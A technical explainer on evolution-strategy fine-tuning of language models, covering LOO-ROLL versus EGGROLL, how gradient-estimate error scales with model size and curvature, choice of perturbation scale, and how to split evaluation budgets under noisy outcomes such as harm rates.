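The released version of EGGROLL scores an antithetic pair for every direction. Kaya and Hashemi propose LOO-ROLL, short for "leave one out" ROLL. Like LOREN, it scores one model per direction and subtracts from each score the average of all the others. This is the same as subtracting the population mean, apart from a constant factor close to 1, so LOO-ROLL is in effect Qiu and colleagues' estimate with low-rank noise.

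Dropping the pairs lets the same number of evaluations test twice as many directions. On a straight slope, this roughly halves the squared error, and in tests on blocks of Qwen3-0.6B it cut the squared error by 49 to 50%. However, pairs help least on a straight slope, because there is no curvature to cancel.

Kaya and Hashemi compared LOO-ROLL with EGGROLL in 14 settings, with five pairs of runs in each. They used SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The table gives LOO-ROLL's average lead, in percentage points, for seven of the settings. With equal steps, LOO-ROLL uses half as many evaluations as EGGROLL. With equal evaluations, it tests twice as many directions per step. With equal time, it keeps training until it has run for as long as EGGROLL.

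| Model | Task | Equal steps | Equal evaluations | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Countdown | −4.1 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | +5.4 | −4.8 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | +0.9 | −1.1 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | +0.4 | −0.1 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +8.1 |

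Given equal time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11 of the 14 settings, or nine after correcting for multiple comparisons, and never significantly worse. With equal numbers of evaluations, 13 of the 14 differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Halving the error of each update therefore had almost no effect on accuracy, and the gains came from making more updates.

A likely explanation is that both methods used the same learning rate. Averaging more directions reduces the random movement in a step, but it doesn't make the step go further along the true gradient. A higher learning rate would, so EGGROLL might make up some of the difference if the learning rate were tuned separately for each method.

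Part of the advantage at equal time may also come from the software. Halving the evaluations should at most double the number of steps, but on the reward-based tasks LOO-ROLL completed 2.2 to 2.7 times as many steps as EGGROLL. On MATH problems with the 14-billion-weight model, LOO-ROLL averaged 523 steps in 29 hours, while EGGROLL made 200.

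## How the error grows with the number of weights

Even a population of a million gives a very poor estimate of the gradient when a model has billions of weights. With 7 billion weights and 30 directions, each step moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Training can still work, probably because most of the irrelevant movement does little harm.

### The variance of the estimate

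Suppose the score changes linearly over the length of a perturbation and contains no measurement noise. Let d be the number of weights, g the true gradient, ‖g‖ its length, and N the number of random directions, each scored with an antithetic pair of models. The component of a direction ε along the gradient is a random number u with mean 0 and variance 1. The rest of ε, written ε⊥, lies in the other d − 1 dimensions and does not affect the score.

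The pair measures a slope of ‖g‖ × u, and ES multiplies this slope by ε. The resulting estimate also has two parts:

- along the gradient: ‖g‖ × u²
- in all other directions: ‖g‖ × u × ε⊥

Because u² averages 1, the first part averages ‖g‖, which is correct, and its variance is 2‖g‖². The second part averages zero, but each of its d − 1 entries has a variance of ‖g‖². The total for one direction is (d + 1)‖g‖², and averaging N independent directions divides it by N:

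total variance = (d + 1)‖g‖² / N

When N is much smaller than d, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(N/d). For a model with 7 billion weights, this gives:

| Directions (N) | Cosine with the gradient | Irrelevant movement per unit of useful movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000012 | 84,000 |
| 30 | 0.000065 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00038 | 2,600 |
| 1 million | 0.012 | 84 |
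| 7 billion | 0.71 | 1 |

With 30 directions, the angle between the estimate and the gradient is 89.996 degrees. Reducing it to 45 degrees takes as many directions as there are weights, and a developer who could make that many measurements could test each weight separately instead. Scoring one model per direction and subtracting the population mean gives almost the same figures.

Dailey and colleagues derive the same ratio for updates with normalized scores. Each step has an average length of α along the gradient and α√((d − 1)/N) in all other directions combined. At the usual learning rate of 0.0005, a step moves the model an average of 0.0005 units along the gradient and about 7.6 units perpendicular to it.

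On a straight slope, the sideways movement does not affect the score, so the average gain per step is α‖g‖ for any d and N. Having more weights therefore slows training only if the objective is curved.

### Classical bounds

A standard inequality in optimization theory shows how curvature and error combine. For a loss L, a learning rate η and an unbiased gradient estimate, it limits the average change in one step:

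change in L ≤ −η‖g‖² + ½η²ℓ × (average squared length of the estimate)

Here ℓ is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction. The first term is the progress from moving downhill, and the second is the most progress that curvature can undo. The squared length is ‖g‖² with the exact gradient, but random directions make it larger by a factor of about d/N, or 233 million for d = 7 billion and N = 30. Malladi and colleagues point out that the largest safe learning rate then falls by the same factor, and so does the guaranteed progress per step. A task that takes 500 steps of ordinary gradient descent could then take more than 100 billion steps.

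*Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) proves that methods using random normal directions usually need at most d times as many iterations as gradient methods, where d is the number of weights. This is an upper bound, so a better method might avoid the factor of d.

*Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) shows that, for the class of problems it studies, methods that measure pairs of function values have an error up to √d times that of stochastic gradient methods after the same number of steps, where d is the number of weights. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, matching the gradient methods can take up to d times as many steps. The paper also proves that no method based on function values can do much better on every problem in the class.

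*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies strongly convex functions, which curve upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction. With T noisy measurements of such a function's value, the worst-case error can't shrink faster than about 1/√T, whereas noisy gradients allow 1/T.

All three papers derive their main results for convex functions, which have no separate dips to get stuck in. A language model's objective isn't convex, but dropping that assumption makes the general problem harder, so non-convexity can't explain why ES works. It matters more that these are worst-case results. A lower bound means that some function in the class takes that long to optimize, typically one in which every direction matters, and a pretrained model may be much easier.

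### Effective rank

Malladi and colleagues prove that the slowdown depends on how many directions the loss curves appreciably in. They measure this with the effective rank r, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. Suppose 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 7 billion have a curvature of 0.00000001 each. The sum is 100 + 70, so the effective rank is 170.

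Random noise moves the model about equally in all directions, so the damage depends on the sum of the curvatures. The classical inequality in effect replaces every curvature with the largest one, ℓ, which makes the sum ℓ × d. If the effective rank is r, the sum is at most ℓ × r, and the slowdown is proportional to r/N instead of d/N. In the example, MeZO would need on the order of 170 times as many steps as gradient descent, rather than 7 billion times.

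The theorem requires the effective rank to stay low throughout the region that a step can reach. A second result, which covers the whole training run, also assumes that the gradient is zero only where the loss is at its minimum, and that variation between batches shrinks as the loss does. Under these assumptions, the total number of steps grows by a factor of order r/N + 1.

The researchers did not measure r for a language model because doing so would take too much computation. They assume it is low because prompts make the new task resemble pretraining, and because other studies of trained networks found only a few large curvatures. Their best evidence, also indirect, is that training a small adapter with MeZO was not substantially faster than training all the weights. If the number of weights controlled the speed, the adapter should have trained far faster.

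*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) provides earlier evidence for this. It shows that adjusting a small number of parameters that together control all the weights can be as effective as adjusting each weight freely. Malladi and colleagues cite fewer than 200 parameters for some tasks. If such a small random slice of weight space contains a good model, the full space must contain many, so many directions must lead from one good model to another without raising the loss.

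Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that the number of appreciably curved directions doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model. Most of the weights added in a larger model would then contribute only flat directions. They base this partly on training runs in which the reward rises, peaks and then falls. A simple 128-dimensional quadratic model reproduces the pattern. Its 16 sharply curved directions (curvature 1) produce fast early gains, while noise slowly builds up in the other 112 (curvature 0.05).

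This explanation also implies that low effective rank protects a short training run better than a long one. In the quadratic model, every curved direction eventually reduces the reward by about the same amount, however slight its curvature. Flatter directions take longer to have this effect, and only perfectly flat ones never have it.

Like Malladi and colleagues, Liang and colleagues don't measure the curvatures. Cognizant, where two of the researchers work, nevertheless presents the lower effective curvature dimension of larger models as a finding in its summary, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026). In the quadratic model, a few sharp directions can produce the rise and fall, but other mechanisms might too.

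### What a step gains and loses

Dailey and colleagues calculate the average effect of one ES step on a curved objective. Leaving out smaller terms, the unperturbed model's score changes by:

α × ρ × ‖g‖ − α² × tr(Q) / (2N)

The first term is the gain from moving along the gradient. The factor ρ is the correlation between the perturbed models' scores and how far each model moved along the gradient. It is 1 when the scores are exact and change linearly with the weights, and lower when measurement noise or uneven curvature affects them.

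The second term is the average drop in score caused by the random part of the step. Q is the matrix of curvatures, with positive curvature meaning that the score bends downward, and tr(Q) is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. The random part of a step moves each weight up or down by about α/√N. A random movement with variance v along a weight with curvature q lowers the score by an average of qv/2. Setting v = α²/N and summing over all the weights gives the second term.

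A step improves the model on average when the learning rate α is below 2Nρ‖g‖/tr(Q). If the average curvature per weight stays the same as models grow, tr(Q) is proportional to d, so the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to N/d, which is the classical result. If new weights add little curvature, tr(Q) and the safe learning rate hardly change.

The formula also explains how a population of 30 can be enough. Suppose a step gains 0.4 points from the gradient and loses 3/N points to curvature:

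| Population | Gain | Penalty | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.03 | +0.37 |

Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles. At several points in the run, they drew 30 independent updates for each population size and measured how much each update improved the model. The average update made the model worse with 5 perturbed models but clearly improved it with 30, and going to 100 added little. Larger populations kept shortening the steps by removing more of the sideways movement, but beyond about 30 this no longer helped.

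The plateau occurs at a fixed learning rate. In the example, doubling α at a population of 100 would double the gain to 0.8 and quadruple the penalty to 0.12, for a net change of 0.68. The formula predicts an improvement proportional to N when the learning rate is set to its best value for each population. The experiment therefore shows only that populations above 30 are of little use without a higher learning rate.

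The right population size also depends on the outcome being optimized. Suppose an assistant's harm rate has a tenth of the slope of a puzzle score but the same curvature. At the same learning rate, the population must be ten times larger to stay equally far from the point where steps make the outcome worse. With the same population, even the best learning rate would give only a hundredth of the improvement per step.

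### How the parent improves when every perturbed model is worse

The same formula resolves the paradox that Dailey and colleagues named. A perturbed model loses an average of σ² × tr(Q)/2 to curvature. The parent's penalty from an update step has the same form, with α²/N in place of σ². At α = 0.0005, N = 30 and σ = 0.001, the parent loses only 1/120 as much as a perturbed model does on average. If the perturbed models score an average of 6 points below the parent, curvature lowers the parent's score by only 0.05 points in the step, so even a modest gain along the gradient can outweigh it.

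Subtracting the population mean removes the loss that all the perturbed models share. At 7 billion weights, the perturbations typically differ in length by less than a thousandth of a percent, so if the curvature is spread over many directions, the models share nearly all of their loss.

In their main experiments, Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B for 500 steps on Sudoku and on Countdown, scoring every model on the same 800 problems. At the start, a substantial share of the perturbed models beat their parent. Partway through training, this share fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with OLMo 2 7B. It also happened with an image classifier of 60,000 weights trained from scratch, so the paradox doesn't depend on pretraining.

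They tested the explanation in three ways:

- **Distance.** They perturbed saved models in 300 random directions at several sizes. Around the original model, larger perturbations spread the scores out but barely changed the average. By step 100, they clearly lowered the average, and by step 500 on Sudoku, perturbations of the size used in training scored several standard deviations below the parent.
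- **Ranking.** Directions that scored relatively well at one perturbation size usually also did so at others, although the agreement weakened as the sizes diverged. Rankings among poor models therefore still contained information about smaller, beneficial changes.
- **Averaging.** Moving a short distance towards only the best of the 30 perturbed models also improved the parent, but less than the usual weighted average did.

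Training got worse when σ was small enough for some perturbed models to beat their parent, because the perturbed models' scores then differed too little to stand out from the noise. If no perturbed model beats its parent, that alone is not a reason to reduce σ.

The size of the gap also gives a minimum for the effective rank. In the quadratic model, if the population's mean score is k standard deviations below the parent's score, the effective rank is at least 2k². A gap of five standard deviations therefore implies at least 50 appreciably curved directions. This bound uses a slightly different definition of effective rank, the square of the sum of the curvatures divided by the sum of their squares. The gap doesn't give a maximum, so the paradox is compatible with a low effective rank but doesn't prove it.

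### Improving perturbations near pretrained weights

Another explanation is that large pretrained models have many better models close to them in weight space. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) perturbed Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.005. The share of perturbations that improved performance on a task by a given margin, such as five percentage points, rose steadily with model size.

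They then tested RandOpt, which scores thousands of random perturbations of the model's weights, keeps the best 50 and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. With 2,000 perturbations, it brought a 7-billion-weight OLMo model to 70% accuracy on Countdown in 3.2 minutes on 200 processors. In most of their tests, it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same amount of training computation.

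The comparison favors random guessing because RandOpt runs 50 models for every answer. Keeping only the best model worked much less well. When the other methods also voted over 50 answers on Countdown, each reached about 79%. Much of the improvement also came from formatting. On grade-school math problems with a 3-billion-weight model, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from fixing the format of answers the original model had already got right, and 12.3 points came from solving problems it had got wrong.

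The effect requires pretraining. RandOpt failed on models without pretraining and on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. In a small experiment with networks that predict curves, Gan and Isola found that perturbing the trained weights produced useful variation only after training on several kinds of curve. Without training, perturbations had almost no effect on the predictions. After training on straight lines alone, the network already predicted a test line almost perfectly, so perturbations could do little to improve it.

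On a straight slope, half of all random perturbations raise the score, however many weights there are. Liang and colleagues used ES to probe models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and found that small populations contained improving perturbations at every size. A straight slope would produce the same result, so this doesn't by itself show that only a few directions are curved.

The size of the improvements is more informative. On a slope, the score typically changes by σ‖g‖, so frequent gains of five points mean that the slope is steep relative to the length of the perturbation. Gan and Isola found that most perturbations improved accuracy on some tasks. For those tasks, the original model must be at a dip in the score, where random changes to the weights help on average.

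These conditions don't last, because fine-tuning moves the model out of the dip and uses up the easy gains. By step 100 in the Sudoku and Countdown runs, random movement was already harmful. Having many better models nearby can explain a fast start, but later progress depends on averaging many perturbations.

Across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, the perturbations that most improved performance on one task tended to reduce it on others. A developer who selects models by a single outcome, such as a low complaint rate, should therefore check what else has changed.

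### The case for a smaller search space

In *HYPER-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that searching all the weights directly is ineffective and unstable in large models. They prove that as the number of weights d grows, even the best-aligned direction in a realistic population approaches perpendicular to the gradient. Among 30 random directions in a model with 7 billion weights, the largest cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.00003. They also prove that movement unrelated to the gradient builds up over many steps.

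Both proofs agree with the variance formula, but neither shows that training must fail. A small cosine doesn't prevent progress if the step is long and the sideways movement does little harm. Whether that movement matters depends on the curvature penalty, which neither proof includes. The second proof also assumes that the useful part of the update is negligible.

Their alternative uses gradients to find promising directions, then uses an evolution strategy to combine them. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, it works as follows:

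1. Divide the training problems into ten groups by the number of reasoning steps they require.
2. Train a separate LoRA adapter on each group with just seven steps of GRPO.
3. Use CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns the shape of its search distribution, to decide how to combine the adapters in each of 48 groups of layers. Each adapter has two settings per group, which gives 48 × 10 × 2 = 960 variables.

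With 960 variables and 30 random directions, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.17, and irrelevant movement falls from 15,000 times the useful movement to less than 6 times. However, the search can only combine what the ten adapters have learned.

| Method | Average on four arithmetic tests, 0.5B model | Same average, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with LoRA | 56.2% | 73.5% |
| CMA-ES on LoRA weights | 52.8% | 72.0% |
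| HYPER-ES | 57.1% | 74.3% |

The choice of directions matters more than the smaller number of variables. When Gu and colleagues replaced the ten adapters with random directions, the average on the 0.5B model fell to 47.6%. HYPER-ES beats GRPO by less than one point on either model, although it used about 10% fewer training samples for gradient updates.

These results are weak evidence against direct ES because the table compares HYPER-ES with CMA-ES on adapter weights, not with the simpler method that perturbs every weight and averages the results. That simpler method has trained models with billions of weights using populations of 30, so the claim that direct search is ineffective is too broad.

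A further drawback of HYPER-ES is that it trains its adapters with GRPO, which needs a reward for each response, and some aggregate outcomes don't provide one. A developer could train the adapters on rough substitutes, such as a judge's ratings of helpfulness and caution, and then use the measured complaint rate to choose how to combine the adapters. This would suit a developer who has good guesses about which changes might help but doesn't know how much of each to apply.

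### How small σ has to be

The variance formula assumes that the score is linear over the length of a perturbation, which is about σ√d. Sarkar and colleagues, who developed EGGROLL, prove that ES recovers the true gradient in very large models if σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2). The perturbations then get shorter as the number of weights grows, and the score becomes nearly linear over their length.

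They distinguish three cases:

- **σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2).** The average update approaches the true gradient.
- **σ shrinks at the same rate as d^(−1/2).** The update also reflects how the curvature changes from place to place, and this effect doesn't disappear as models grow.
- **σ shrinks more slowly than d^(−1/2).** For some smooth objectives, the error in the average update grows without limit, in proportion to σ²d.

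This error is a bias, so a larger population doesn't reduce it. Like the bias of low-rank noise, it comes from changes in curvature. With rank-1 noise, a stricter condition must hold for the theorem to guarantee the true gradient.

Developers don't follow the rule. At 7 billion weights, d^(−1/2) is about 0.000012, so the usual σ of 0.001 is about 84 times as large. Qiu and colleagues used the same σ for models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, so the length of the perturbations grew from 22 to 89. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, so no result from a single model can contradict it. But keeping σ fixed as models grow falls under the third case, where the bias could, in the worst case, be on the order of σ²d. With 7 billion weights and a σ of 0.001, that is 7,000 times the size of an ordinary gradient. Three of the theorem's assumptions help explain why the bias doesn't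 get that large in practice.

The theorem assumes that the combined length of all the weights doesn't grow with d. If that length were 1, a typical weight in a 7-billion-weight model would be about 0.000012. Real weights are much larger. A common starting value in a matrix 4,096 wide is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, which gives 7 billion weights a combined length of about 1,300. A perturbation of length 84 changes these weights by about 6%, which is much less extreme than the factor of 84 would lead one to expect. Rescaling the weights to a length of 1 would bring σ below d^(−1/2), but it would also multiply the slope by 1,300 and the curvature by 1.7 million. The theorem also requires limits on the slope and curvature, so rescaling doesn't settle the question.

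The theorem assumes that the score has no jumps within a region of fixed size around the current weights. Greedy decoding breaks this assumption. It also leaves the score flat between jumps, where the exact gradient is zero, so matching it would be useless. A σ small enough to avoid every jump would give all the perturbed models the same score. Dailey and colleagues measured accuracy along a random direction and found many fluctuations much narrower than a normal perturbation, so ES needs a σ large enough to average over them.

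**Changes in curvature.** The worst-case bias arises when changes in curvature along billions of weights add up. If the curvature changes along only r directions, the bias is on the order of σ²r instead of σ²d. With σ = 0.001, r = 10,000 and d = 7 billion, the bias is about 0.01 instead of 7,000. Sarkar and colleagues note that in standard theoretical models of very wide networks, changes in curvature become smaller as the network grows. This is probably the most important of the three reasons because it limits the bias directly, but nobody appears to have measured it in a full-size language model.

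The assumptions about weight length and smoothness fail in practice, and the allowance for changing curvature is probably far too pessimistic, so d^(−1/2) is not a useful rule for choosing σ. It is better to score the same perturbations at two sizes, as Dailey and colleagues did, and compare the rankings. If the rankings agree, both sizes are probably measuring the same slope. If they don't, σ may be too large, or the scores may be too noisy to rank the models.

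## How outcome noise adds to the error, and how to spend a budget

With exact scores, the error of an ES update comes from testing too few directions. Scores measured on conversations also contain outcome noise, which in a small cohort can easily be larger than the difference between two perturbed models. ES spreads this noise over every weight. A larger cohort reduces the noise in each score, but with a fixed number of conversations, scoring more models on smaller cohorts is usually better.

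### The extra variance

Suppose each measured score is the model's true score plus an independent random error with standard deviation s. The antithetic estimate subtracts one score from another, so the error in the difference has a variance of 2s². Dividing the difference by 2σ divides that variance by 4σ², which leaves s²/(2σ²). ES then multiplies by the noise ε, which has d entries with a variance of 1 each, so the errors across all the weights add up to ds²/(2σ²). Averaging N independent directions divides the total by N:

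extra variance = ds² / (2σ²N)

The variance with exact scores is about d‖g‖²/N, where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. Together they give:

total variance ≈ (d/N) × (‖g‖² + s²/(2σ²))

Both terms are proportional to d, so for a given slope, outcome noise worsens the estimate by the same factor in a small model as in a large one. Halving σ quadruples the noise term, and it takes a cohort four times as large to offset this.

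In the running example, the assistant's harm rate is 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that the perturbed models' true harm rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On a straight slope, this standard deviation equals σ‖g‖, so ‖g‖ is 1 when σ is 0.001 and scores are written as shares. With a cohort of 1,000, s is 0.0031 and s²/(2σ²) is about 5, so outcome noise adds about five times as much variance as the random choice of directions.

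Using antithetic pairs does not reduce the variance that independent noise adds. If each model has its own perturbation direction and ES subtracts the population mean, the added variance is ds²/σ² divided by the number of models. Pairing the same models halves the number of directions but also halves the noise variance in each direction's estimate, so the total is the same.

### How much of each step is useful

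The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues normalizes the scores, so every step has nearly the same length however noisy they are. Noise instead reduces the part of the step that goes along the gradient. Dailey and colleagues calculate that, on a straight slope, it shrinks on average by the factor

ρ = σ‖g‖ / √(σ²‖g‖² + s²)

The table applies this to the running example with a population of 30.

| Cohort (M) | Outcome noise (s), percentage points | ρ | Steps that improve the model | Conversations per step |
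|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 71% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 94% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | 3 million |

With cohorts of 100, the average step gains a tenth of what it would with exact scores, and 29% of steps make the model worse. The random sideways movement is as large as before, so the curvature penalty stays the same while the gain shrinks. The largest safe learning rate is proportional to ρ, so a rate that works on a puzzle with exact answers could steadily damage a model trained on a harm rate.

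A developer can estimate the true spread between models by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores. At M = 1,000, the measured scores would have a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.31 from noise alone. Distinguishing the two takes roughly 1,000 scored models, or 33 steps with a population of 30. The calculation also needs a reliable value for s. If harms occur in clusters, the usual formula for independent conversations understates s, and scoring the unperturbed model on several separate cohorts gives a better estimate.

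### The best perturbation scale

Longer perturbations spread the true scores further apart without adding outcome noise, so on a straight slope σ should be as large as possible. Curvature sets the limit. It affects some perturbed models more than others for reasons unrelated to the gradient, and this variation grows faster with σ than the useful differences do. With both effects included, the factor becomes

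ρ = ‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + s²/σ² + σ²tr(Q²)/2)

Here Q is the matrix of curvatures, and tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures over all its principal directions. The factor is highest when the noise term and the curvature term are equal, which gives

best σ = (2s² / tr(Q²))^(1/4)

The best σ changes slowly with the noise. Cutting the cohort from 10,000 to 100 makes s ten times larger but the best σ only 3.2 times larger. Dailey and colleagues tried a range of σ values on Sudoku with a 7-billion-weight model and found that performance after 300 steps was worse at both extremes. They leave open whether a developer could estimate the noise and curvature accurately enough during a run to set σ by formula. For now, the practical way to choose σ is to do short trial runs.

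The σ that gives the best direction can be too large to use with live users. In the same quadratic model, the perturbed models at that σ score on average s√(r/2) below their parent, where r is the effective rank. With a cohort of 1,000 and an effective rank of 100, the drop is 2.2 percentage points, so a parent with a 1% harm rate would produce perturbed models with an average harm rate of about 3.2%. This harms no one if the users are simulated, but with real users the developer would want a smaller σ and would need many more conversations to compensate.

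### Many small cohorts or a few large ones

Researchers in evolutionary computation call scoring the same candidate repeatedly "explicit averaging" and using a larger population "implicit averaging". *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) illustrates the two extremes with a budget of 1,024 evaluations per step, enough to score 1,024 candidates once each or four candidates 256 times each.

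For ES, the variance formula is enough to decide how to split the budget when the outcome is a plain average. The cosine between the update and the true gradient is about ρ√(N/d), so N noisy models give as good a direction as Nρ² models with exact scores. The next table compares different ways to divide 300,000 conversations, with the same harm rate and spread as before.

| Models (N) | Conversations per model (M) | ρ | Equivalent number of exact scores (Nρ²) |
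|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.71 | 15 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 28 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 30 |

Smaller cohorts always do at least slightly better, because a conversation with a new model adds a direction, while another conversation with an already scored model only refines the measurement of one direction. The noise averages out in the update equally well either way.

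The benefit of smaller cohorts levels off quickly, because the last column equals the total number of conversations divided by (M + K). K is the cohort size at which the outcome noise equals the true spread between models, about 9,900 here. A cohort of 10,000 wastes half the budget, while a cohort of 1,000 wastes only 9%, so there is little reason to go much lower. Because the outcome is rare, 300,000 conversations give no better a direction than 30 exact scores, however the developer divides them.

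To benefit from the smaller cohorts, the developer must also raise the learning rate. At a fixed rate, the average gain per step depends on ρ but not on N, so 3,000 models with cohorts of 100 would make about a seventh of the progress of 30 models with cohorts of 10,000. According to Dailey and colleagues, the best learning rate is proportional to Nρ, and the improvement at that rate to Nρ². The best rate for the 3,000 models is therefore 14 times as high, and would give twice the improvement per step.

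The developer could instead spread the 3,000 models over 100 short steps of 30 models each. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) proves that the total movement has the same average and variance either way if the score varies smoothly with the weights and the learning rate is proportional to the number of models per step. The result assumes that scores are not normalized and that the slopes stay roughly constant. If an outcome takes two weeks to appear, the single large step saves almost four years. If it appears immediately, the short steps are safer because each one starts from an updated model.

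Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, provide some evidence from real training. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, with populations of 8 to 64. These are the smoothed training rewards:

| Population and steps | Models scored | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
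| 16 for 200 steps | 3,200 | 0.500 | 0.831 | 0.897 |
| 32 for 100 steps | 3,200 | 0.510 | 0.826 | 0.896 |
| 32 for 200 steps | 6,400 | 0.518 | 0.837 | 0.897 |
| 64 for 100 steps | 6,400 | 0.509 | 0.824 | 0.896 |

For the same number of scored models, more steps with a smaller population usually did slightly better. The exception was the smallest model, which needed a population of at least 32. With a population of 8, its reward fell from 0.478 at step 100 to 0.442 at step 300. Ba and colleagues conclude that larger models can use smaller populations. The table is weak evidence about how best to divide a budget, because the differences are small and each reward is an average over many recent steps. But it suggests that populations above 32 add little unless the learning rate rises with them.

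Older theory mostly supports the same conclusion. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* cites theoretical studies that favour larger populations over repeated scoring, especially on spherical and quadratic functions, but cautions that the advantage may not extend to other problems. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) studied an algorithm that keeps one candidate and replaces it only when a new one appears at least as good. On one artificial problem, scoring each candidate more often reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial, but scoring too often made it exponential again. They also constructed problems that can be solved efficiently with a population but not with any fixed number of repeats. These results are only a loose guide to ES because it averages all its candidates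 instead of choosing between two, so a wrong ranking does less damage.

### Why larger cohorts are sometimes necessary

Some outcomes can't be measured in a small cohort. Suppose an assistant recommends one novel per conversation, and the score is the number of distinct novels across the cohort. If one model picks evenly at random from 50 novels and another from 5,000, ten conversations produce about 9 and 10 distinct titles. With 10,000 conversations, the counts are 50 and about 4,300. Maximizing the score from ten conversations would therefore barely reward the diversity the developer wants. Tail outcomes also need a minimum cohort size, since the worst 1% of 100 conversations is a single conversation.

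Each perturbed model also has a fixed cost, whatever the size of its cohort. The program has to generate its noise and load its weights, small cohorts make poor use of a GPU unless the noise is low-rank, and a model that will talk to real users needs safety tests first. Suppose this overhead is worth C conversations per model. Maximizing Nρ² for a fixed total budget then gives a simple rule:

best M = √(C × K)

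With K = 9,900, the best cohort is about 100 conversations if the overhead is equivalent to one conversation and about 1,000 if it is equivalent to 100. If each model needs a safety test of 10,000 conversations, the best cohort is also about 10,000. Low-overhead simulations and live tests of the same assistant should therefore use very different cohort sizes.

Severe but very rare outcomes are a problem at any cohort size. Averaging M conversations divides the noise by √M only if the outcome has finite variance. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (2024) notes that the benefit of averaging is unclear for heavy-tailed outcomes, where a few extreme values dominate the total. Money lost to bad advice could behave like this, because one ruined investor may outweigh thousands of minor losses. Capping the loss counted for each conversation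 makes the variance finite, but all losses above the cap then count the same in training.

### Giving every model the same conditions

Part of the noise comes from which prompts a model receives. If every perturbed model gets the same prompts, a difficult batch lowers all their scores together, and subtracting the population mean removes the shared part. This technique is called common random numbers. If c is the correlation between the noise in two models' scores, the remaining noise variance is 1 − c times the original. This reduces the noise as much as making the cohort 1/(1 − c) times as large, without any extra evaluations.

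How much sharing prompts helps depends on how the harms are spread across prompts. If every prompt has a 1% chance of leading to harm, all the noise comes from randomness in the responses, and sharing prompts doesn't reduce it. If all the harm comes from 2% of prompts, each of which leads to harm half the time, sharing prompts removes about half the noise variance.

If a developer can identify those risky prompts, a cohort of 1,000 of them would measure the overall harm rate as precisely as 99,000 ordinary ones. But the score would miss new harms on the other 98% of prompts, so the developer would still have to check those separately.

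Sharing the random seeds that select each token should in principle remove some of the remaining luck. Ba and colleagues tested this on antithetic pairs of perturbations of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. They measured the correlation between the two scores in a pair, and the ratio of the variance of their difference to the variance of a single score. This ratio would be 2 if the scores were independent and had equal variances.

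| Score | σ | Shared conditions | Correlation | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss on a sentiment task | 0.001 | same examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Correctness of new answers on GSM8K | 0.001 | same seeds | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Correctness of new answers on GSM8K | 0.001 | different seeds | 0.02 | 2.78 |
| Correctness of new answers on GSM8K | 0.0001 | same seeds | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Correctness of new answers on GSM8K | 0.0001 | different seeds | 0.05 | 2.38 |

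Pairing cancels most of the noise in a supervised loss but very little when the model writes new answers. Once a perturbed model picks a different token, the rest of its answer is conditioned on different text, and sharing a seed no longer keeps the answers similar. With σ = 0.0001, the two models generate the same text for longer, but the smaller σ also makes the noise variance in the gradient estimate 100 times larger before any cancellation. After cancellation, the variance is still about 41 times as large as with σ = 0.001.

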